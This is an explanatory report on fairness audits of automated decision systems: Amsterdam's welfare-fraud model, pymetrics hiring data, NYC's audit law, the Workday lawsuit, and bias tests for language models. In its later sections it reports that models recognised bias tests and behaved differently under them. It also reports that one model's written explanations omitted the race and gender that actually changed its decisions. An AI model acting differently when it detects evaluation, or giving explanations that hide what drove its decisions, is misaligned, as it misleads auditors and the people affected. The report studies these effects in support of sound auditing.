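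But the theorem about conflicting measures rules out only exact equality on all of them at once. Moving closer to equality on one measure does not always mean moving further from it on another, as the city's own figures show. Suppose officials cancelled a random fifth of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants. The selection rate, false positive share and false positive rate for that group would each fall by a fifth. The false discovery rate would stay the same on average, because the cancelled flags are as likely to be wrong as the others.

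| | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 7.9 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.2 points |

Three of the four gaps shrink and the fourth doesn't grow, but the city would catch 47% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating instead of 59%. It would also be using nationality in the decision itself, which would be hard to justify legally, so this is not a policy to recommend. A more accurate model could narrow all four gaps without catching fewer of these applications.

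Lighthouse Reports has better evidence for its claim that a correction for one group *can* make things worse for another, since the result for parents is an example.

### What the city concluded

The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, published an account of the project under the model's Dutch name, *Slimme Check* (2024). According to this account, the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

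The first part conflicts with the reporters' findings. If investigations increased and the share that were justified hardly changed, the number of needless investigations must have increased too. Openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures for its claim, while Lighthouse Reports had the counts for each group, so the Lighthouse version is better supported. Its data are imperfect, though, because the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some of the figures it supplied for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report.

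The pilot was so small that its results on bias seem inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed it, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year of testing. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

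Caseworkers would not meet a standard of certainty either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it also meant going back to the old process, which the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Those who opposed it from the start

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard about the plan in late 2021. The city took some of its advice, using fewer inputs and dropping age, but in March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. This objection would apply even if the model had treated every group equally.

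The council's distrust may be typical of people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a person and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. People not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

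Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting for nationality would not protect smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in particular postcodes. The larger gap for parents, which the city had not looked for, supports his point that such biases are easy to miss. He also thought the city had not shown it needed the model, and suggested building one to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

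Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) opposes all such risk profiling by governments. It argues that there is no reliable ground truth for fraud, so developers use unintentional mistakes in applications as a proxy. This criticism applies only partly to Smart Check, because the city was looking for incorrect applications, and an investigator can check whether an application is correct more easily than whether the applicant meant to deceive. Amnesty International also argues that these systems will inevitably discriminate. The Amsterdam pilot was too small to establish that, but it showed that passing a bias test on stored data gives little assurance that a model will treat new applicants fairly.

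Weerts takes a position between Amnesty's and the city's. Her report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), concludes that measurements and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination, because a difference in rates does not show whether there is a good reason for it. But in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says a carefully built system should be possible in some cases, though it may cost so much that preventing fraud in other ways would make more sense.

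Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, did not assume the caseworkers were fair, and told the reporters that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

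## A hiring algorithm that passed its bias audit

Amsterdam let reporters test its model, but companies that sell hiring software seldom allow this, so employers often rely on the vendor's own audit. Pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants for many large employers, published an analysis showing no racial gap big enough to concern American regulators, and later gave its records to independent researchers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also found that the gap looks small when all jobs are counted together. But when the researchers tested jobs separately, about one in ten showed a substantial gap between Black applicants and the most favoured group.

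### How pymetrics picked applicants

The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. pymetrics stored the results and reused them if the person applied within the next 330 days for another position it screened.

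For each client, pymetrics trained a model using at least 50 players from the employer's current staff in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5, on average 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers probably rejected most of the others without reading their applications, although the researchers could not see the final decisions.

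The label "current employee" is a proxy for being good at the job. It also depends on whom the employer hired in the past, and some of the random profiles may belong to people who would do the job well. If a firm's staff are mostly White and people of different races tend to play the games differently, a model can favour White applicants without being given anyone's race. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Bana says she thinks something like this happened, but stresses that the study has no causal evidence.

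pymetrics aimed to debias every model before using it. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. But as in Amsterdam, equal treatment on stored data may not carry over to new applicants.

### The four-fifths rule

American regulators compare selection rates using the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

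Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. With s₁ and s₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the share selected from both groups combined, the test is:

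z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the software treated both groups alike, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the software recommends 20 of 50 Black applicants and 120 of 200 White applicants. The rates are 40% and 60%, so the impact ratio is 0.67. Since z is −2.55, the position shows adverse impact. With 4 of 10 Black applicants and 24 of 40 White applicants, the ratio would be the same, but z would be only −1.14, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

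A hiring method that fails this test can still be legal. The failure can prompt an investigation or support a lawsuit, but the employer can respond that the method serves a real business need. The applicant can then argue that a less discriminatory method would meet that need equally well.

### One job at a time

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, which passes. The ratios for Asian applicants (53.3% recommended) and Hispanic applicants (56.8%) also pass.

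Pooling positions like this can hide large gaps, as in this example of two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant, but the figures are identical when the two jobs are pooled. A Black applicant rejected for the finance job gets no benefit from other Black applicants being favored for the warehouse job.

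US guidelines assess each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same wherever at least 30 applicants had reported their race:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

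Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms even if the software is fair. To correct for this, the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which requires stronger evidence for each position so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. The last row of the table uses the corrected results.

The result for Black applicants is unlikely to be a product of the method. There were slightly fewer Hispanic applicants, so chance should have affected their results at least as much. But after correction, only 6 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants.

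Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group in each position, it would have recommended another 11,513. The average gap in recommendation rates in these positions was therefore about 29 percentage points.

Bana told Smith that an example with opposite gaps in warehouse and finance jobs was "roughly the pattern we found". But the published figures suggest that large gaps in some positions were mostly diluted by the other positions, rather than cancelled out by opposite gaps. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. A 29-point gap on a quarter of Black applicants' applications averages about seven points over all of them, and the four-fifths rule allows a gap of nearly 12 points when the White selection rate is 58.3%.

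Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss a gap that affects people with a combination of two. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women as a whole, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that showed adverse impact against Black women. Part of this difference may arise because combining characteristics creates more groups, and each is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate.

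Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose a warehouse employer accepts 80% of applicants of each race and a finance employer accepts 20%. If 80 of 100 Black applicants choose finance and 80 of 100 White applicants choose the warehouse, the pooled selection rates are 32% and 68%. The impact ratio is 0.47, although each employer accepts both groups at the same rate. A pooled ratio therefore cannot show whether a tool is fair in any particular job.

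Many jobs had too few applicants to be tested individually, so the researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. The 10.6% figure refers to those 772, although *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies it to all the jobs in the dataset.

### Rejected by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, the same person may fail at all of them. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, so someone who applied to two employers sharing a model could get the same score twice. Few applicants did this. More often, different models scored a person using the same stored game results.

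Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Among those who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none, but there were only 522 people in that group, so 4% is about 20 people.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance. If every position turned down 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were independent, about 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them. The researchers' baseline is more careful because it uses the actual rejection rate of each position a person applied to. Repeated rejection was more common than expected under this baseline for every number of applications they examined.

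The excess could arise without a shared vendor, because separate recruiters would also tend to reject people who are less suited to the jobs they want. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection there closely matched the baseline. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the employers had less reason to agree about who was a poor candidate. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of shared software from that of real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, which limits this finding but not the one on adverse impact.

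The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, with usable results for 939 people. Everyone got recommendations from at least 52 models. But when they simulated people applying to a realistic range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Missing data and untested scores

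Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and those that allowed it may not be typical.

The data end in 2022, a few months after Harver acquired pymetrics, and the models may have changed since. The data also come from a single vendor that assessed applicants with games, so the results may not apply to language models that read CVs. Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

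Much of the hiring took place outside the United States. Only about 35% of applicants who gave a country named the US, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule has no legal force for many of these positions. Bana raised the same point about the vendor's earlier research, which included some overseas positions.

The study also does not test whether the scores predict job performance, which requires data beyond selection rates. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana advises employers to advance a small random sample of applicants the software would reject and see how they perform. If they do as well as the recommended applicants, the tool is excluding people for no benefit. If they do worse, the tool is measuring something useful, but the employer should still look for a less discriminatory way to measure it.

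### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that produce a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit does not have to test whether the tool predicts job performance.

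The city's guidance allows a vendor to give the auditor data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the guidance's worked example appears to merge the data without separating positions or employers. An audit done this way would give the warehouse and finance jobs a racial impact ratio of 1.00. The researchers recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. Bana also advises employers to require this in their contracts with vendors, which they can do without waiting for the city to change its guidance.

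*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the rules.

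Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against the software company Workday raises the question of pooling in court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. He sued in February 2023. He and other applicants allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, much as pymetrics did. Workday disputes this, according to a 2026 article from Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

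Workday did not employ or interview these applicants, so the case depends partly on whether it can be liable as an "agent" of the employers. In July 2024, the court let disparate impact claims proceed on that theory, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The court rejected the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. In 2026, it also allowed claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

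In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claims together. It reasoned that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, from Mealey's, quotes Judge Rita Lin as saying that if statistics proved a net effect, the case would not fail because the policy's effect varied between units or was absent in some.

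More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to split up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer chooses whether to use them, and that its role can be judged only job by job. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data do not include it.

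Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been turned down everywhere. Comparing selection rates by age at employers with and without the features would give the court stronger evidence, though the employers might differ in other ways.

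Both sides could lose from how the data are grouped. Relying on a net effect across all jobs could dilute large gaps in some of them, as happened in the pymetrics data. But if the court requires separate proof for each job, a single applicant will rarely have enough data to test one. The court could avoid this choice by letting the plaintiffs sue together while requiring their statistics to compare people who applied for the same job.

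No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

The US government has moved away from disparate impact, the legal theory behind Mobley's case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported him earlier in the case. It cited its own guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI tools, which was later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 placed the theory under review.

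In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify their staff. Critics say the agency needs the data to find patterns of discrimination. The reports would not have revealed the gaps in the pymetrics data, because they cover current employees, not rejected applicants. But they could help regulators find employers whose data on current staff would be poor training data.

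Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. These are probably the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

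Withdrawing the guidelines would not make disparate impact lawful. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal employment discrimination law in 1991, and applicants can still sue under that law without the government's support. States can also set their own rules. Connecticut, for example, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

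## Stereotype questions, matched résumés and political prompts for language models

An auditor of a hiring tool can count the people it recommended. A general language model is harder to audit this way, because one customer may use it to rank job applicants and another to answer political questions. Developers and researchers therefore test these models mostly on made-up cases. Anthropic, for example, includes tests for bias in the standard safety testing of its recent model Claude Mythos 5.1.

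Three common tests define a good output differently. BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, scores the model's answers against an answer key. A matched-pair test gives the model the same résumé under two names and checks only whether it treats both alike. Political tests prompt the model for help with opposing views, and a judge model (an AI model that grades another model's outputs) assesses whether the two replies are equally good.

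### An answer key for stereotypes

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a hand-built set of multiple-choice questions about nine social dimensions, such as age, religion and disability. Each question has an ambiguous form, which leaves out the facts needed to answer it, and a clear form, which supplies them. The options are two people and "unknown". An item built on this pattern might look like this:

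| Form | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A 78-year-old and a 22-year-old were using the library computers. Who needed help logging in? | Unknown |
| Clear | The same, plus: The 22-year-old had never used this system, and the 78-year-old was busy with a spreadsheet. | The 22-year-old |

Other versions ask who has a good trait, such as being quick with computers. An answer counts as stereotyped if it assigns the bad trait to the older person or the good trait to the younger one.

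BBQ's creators wrote the answer key and had other people check it. Still, marking "unknown" as correct involves a judgement about what counts as evidence. If older people need help with computers more often, guessing the 78-year-old might be right more than half the time. BBQ counts that guess as wrong because the text contains no evidence about these two people.

The bias score for the clear questions is:

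Clear score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1

For the ambiguous questions, the evaluator calculates the same quantity from the answers to those questions, then shrinks it according to how often the model was right:

Ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1]

Both scores run from −100% (every guess goes against the stereotype) to +100% (every guess follows it). Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and the opposite answer to 5. The part in square brackets is 2 × 15 ÷ 20 − 1, or 50%. Accuracy is 80%, so the ambiguous score is 0.2 × 50% = 10%.

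The same model then answers 100 clear questions, and for half of them the correct answer fits the stereotype. It gives 54 stereotyped answers, 42 opposite answers and 4 "unknown" answers, and 92 of the 100 are correct. Its clear score is 2 × 54 ÷ 96 − 1 = 12.5%.

### Scoring near zero without answering well

The table compares that model with three worse ones.

| Model | Ambiguous: accuracy | Ambiguous: bias | Clear: accuracy | Clear: bias |
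|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 80% | 10% | 92% | 12.5% |
| Nearly always answers "unknown" | 98% | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Picks one of the two people at random | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always names the older person | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The second model declines 98 of the ambiguous questions and gives stereotyped answers to the other two. Its bias score is still low because the formula multiplies the bias in its guesses by its error rate, which is only 2%. On the clear questions it declines 90 and answers the other ten correctly, five in each direction. Judged by bias score alone, it looks much better than the first model, although it is little use to anyone who needs an answer. The last model scores zero because naming the older person counts as stereotyped when the trait is bad and as the opposite when it is good, so the two cancel out.

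Declining to answer can also hide what a model would do if it had to choose. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reviews audits of decision models, which pick from a list of options. One audit found no demographic effect in a model called Jev on 1,012 BBQ questions, and attributed this partly to answers going to a "don't know" option. In another audit, removing the option to abstain turned abstentions into confident stereotyped picks. That doesn't make the abstentions wrong, because if a system always offers "don't know" in use, a test without it measures behavior that users will never see. But many hiring systems have to rank everyone, so they can't abstain.

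*Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) defines vacuous neutrality as low measured bias that comes from guessing, abstaining indiscriminately or sticking to one option. The study tested nine small language models on BBQ, and all had bias scores within about 15 points of zero. The Qwen models were closest to zero, but their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 16% on ambiguous questions. Always choosing the same letter would score about 17% if the correct answers were spread evenly over three letters and the score were averaged over them. On questions about disability, one Qwen model named the person from the stereotyped group about 154 times as often as the other person.

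Phi-4-Mini, a model of similar size, had low bias scores and an F1 above 95% on clear questions, so a model can be both competent and low in bias. The best current models are far more capable than any of these nine and are unlikely to fail so crudely. A bias score should still be reported with both accuracy figures, and BBQ itself warns against reading too much into a score near zero.

### How a matched-pair test works

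A tester can check whether a model's answer to "should this person get an interview?" changes with the applicant's name, even though nobody can write an answer key for that question. The method comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which employers gave more call-backs to résumés with White-sounding names than to otherwise identical résumés with Black-sounding names.

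Suppose a model reads 100 résumés, each once with a Black-sounding name and once with a White-sounding one. It invites 40 candidates under both names and 45 under neither. It invites another 11 only under the Black-sounding name and 4 only under the White-sounding one. The interview rates are 51% and 44%, a gap of seven points. Only the 15 résumés where the decision changed carry any information about bias. If names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the test is:

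z = (11 − 4) ÷ √(11 + 4) = 1.81

This falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 1,000 résumés and the same proportions, z would be 5.7.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some decisions would change even if the name on the résumé stayed the same. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that changing demographic details altered models' shortlists about as much as rerunning the same prompt did, and less for GPT-6.1 Sol. A tester who only counts changed decisions could therefore mistake noise for bias. It is more informative to check which group the changes favour, since random changes should favour each group about equally often.

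However, rerunning the same prompt is not always a sufficient comparison. Laya, another decision model, gave identical outputs on every rerun, but small edits to a CV moved nearly all candidates down one or two places, including those in the reference groups. For a model like this, the tester should also compare against a neutral edit, such as changing a hobby.

A matched-pair test would not have found the gaps in the pymetrics data, because those models scored game results, not names. Matched pairs test whether the same application is treated differently, whereas an impact ratio compares outcomes among the people who actually applied.

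### Bias that returns with company details

Earlier studies found that telling a model to ignore race and gender removed the gaps between groups in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the prompt looked more like real hiring. They took 111 real information technology résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

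With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates below two percentage points in all four open models tested. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions but added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

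Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. An 11-point gap can be hard to see in an ordinary audit. For example, interview rates of 61% and 50% would give an impact ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

The cause is unclear. The researchers removed phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from Meta's description, since these might have prompted the models to favour under-represented groups, but the gap stayed about the same size. Small changes to the prompt also had hard-to-predict effects. Asking three commercial models to reason in writing before deciding removed the gap, and adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

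Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. None of the model's written explanations mentioned either, so an employer checking them for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

These prompts were closer to real hiring than earlier ones, but they mostly lacked a detailed job description. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test covered only Black and White candidates and two genders.

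### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations. Concepts often correspond to a direction in these lists, much as gender did in word embeddings. The method finds a direction for race and another for gender, and holds every input at a neutral point along both:

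1. Run the model on made-up decision scenarios that mention people from each group, and average the activations separately for, say, Black and White people.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to length one. This gives the direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u. The midpoint between the two is the neutral value, b.
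4. When the model reads a new résumé, move its activations along u until they reach b.

For an activation v, the last step is:

New v = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If the average position is 4 for Black candidates and 2 for White ones, the neutral value is 3. For a résumé at 3.8 with one name and 2.1 with another, the edit moves both versions to 3 and leaves the part of each activation perpendicular to u unchanged. The researchers applied the edit to every token at every layer.

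A simpler edit would set the position to zero. In the example, zero is far from both groups, so this would give the model values it rarely encounters. In early trials, zeroing left the Gemma-3 models unable to produce valid answers.

In all four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than one. It also worked on a signal that wasn't used to build it. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White university, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this gap too. Differences in prestige between the colleges probably don't fully explain the gap, because a direction built from explicit signals of race would be unlikely to remove a gap caused by prestige alone.

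Most models' scores fell only slightly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B 0.5, Gemma-3 27B 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B 3.7. Where the models had shown no bias, their average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Removing the gender direction from word embeddings left most of the gender information in place elsewhere, which is a reason for caution here. Karvonen and Marks have stronger evidence, because they measured the models' decisions and not just positions along the removed direction. But traces of race or gender could remain in the activations and affect a different task. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which employers do not have if they use GPT or Claude only through the provider's service.

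### Résumé studies in 2026

Later studies differ on which group models favour. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each with twelve male and twelve female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o favoured them most, while Llama 3.3 showed no significant difference. The overall effect is small, but it could decide who gets an interview when many candidates have similar scores.

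An instruction to ignore gender barely reduced the difference, whereas removing the names eliminated nearly all of it. But removing names unexpectedly conflicted with GPT-4o's content filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests. Removing names also leaves in clues such as the alumni groups that Karvonen and Marks tested.

Language models estimated higher salaries for men than for women in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). The study used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries in the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions than for the female versions.

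The male and female versions also differed in wording. One woman was described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and her male counterpart as "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns in 300 of the résumés. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was clear, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording, which a strict matched-pair test would have kept the same.

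These opposite results can both be right. A model might recommend women more often and still predict lower salaries for them, particularly if its training text describes employers paying women less. Interview decisions and salary estimates are different outputs, so no single figure for "gender bias in hiring" covers both.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the most careful test for race, found almost no evidence of bias. It gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In one-at-a-time hiring ratings, applications with Black-sounding names scored 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this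 advantage was too uncertain to count as established.

A null result is only useful if the test could have detected a gap, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps of known size in the rankings. The test reliably detected large gaps but not ones as small as those in dispute. With more data, they could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black-sounding names in the hiring rankings, but they could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or medical care.

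Vohra and Ravikiran found little bias using minimal prompts without company details, but Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran did not test the longer prompts that had produced larger gaps, so their result does not refute the earlier finding. Newer models may have improved, but testing that would require the longer prompts.

### Tests that models recognise

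When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equal every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not clear evidence of fairness. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Results from identical applications therefore reveal little about how a model would rank real people, whose applications always differ.

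To hide the test, the researchers mixed applications of different quality, so that no single prompt looked like an audit, and balanced the names across many prompts. The models' output then mentioned a bias test unprompted only 2% of the time. The rankings still showed no clear racial gap, so in this study test recognition had not been masking a large bias.

The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same scale, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Listing applicants alphabetically could therefore favor some surnames.

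The signal used to indicate a person's group also affects the measured bias. The pain-management study cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The measured bias varied in both size and direction. A model that does not respond to names may still respond to a dialect or a club membership.

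### A model that changed under the same name

Under New York City's law, an employer can rely on a bias audit for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether results for language models last that long, using startup investment rather than hiring. Models read the same pitch many times, with different founder names and universities, and decided whether to invest and how much. The rounds took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

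GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four first-round models still available in the same way a year later. The table shows four of the nine effects measured for it. Each figure is the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation, and a positive figure means the first group received more.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite or other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
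| Female or male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French or White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese or US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Together, the nine effects changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005). No single change was significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and the number of comparisons, so the result does not establish that the preference for French names disappeared. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, and the second and third rounds did not differ detectably, which suggests a change at the provider's end. But the first round's records don't show which model version answered, so the evidence that it was the same version comes from the program that sent the requests.

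A change can also happen much faster. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the five weeks between the second and third rounds. Each model was rerun only once in that time, so it is hard to tell whether a change is lasting or unstable.

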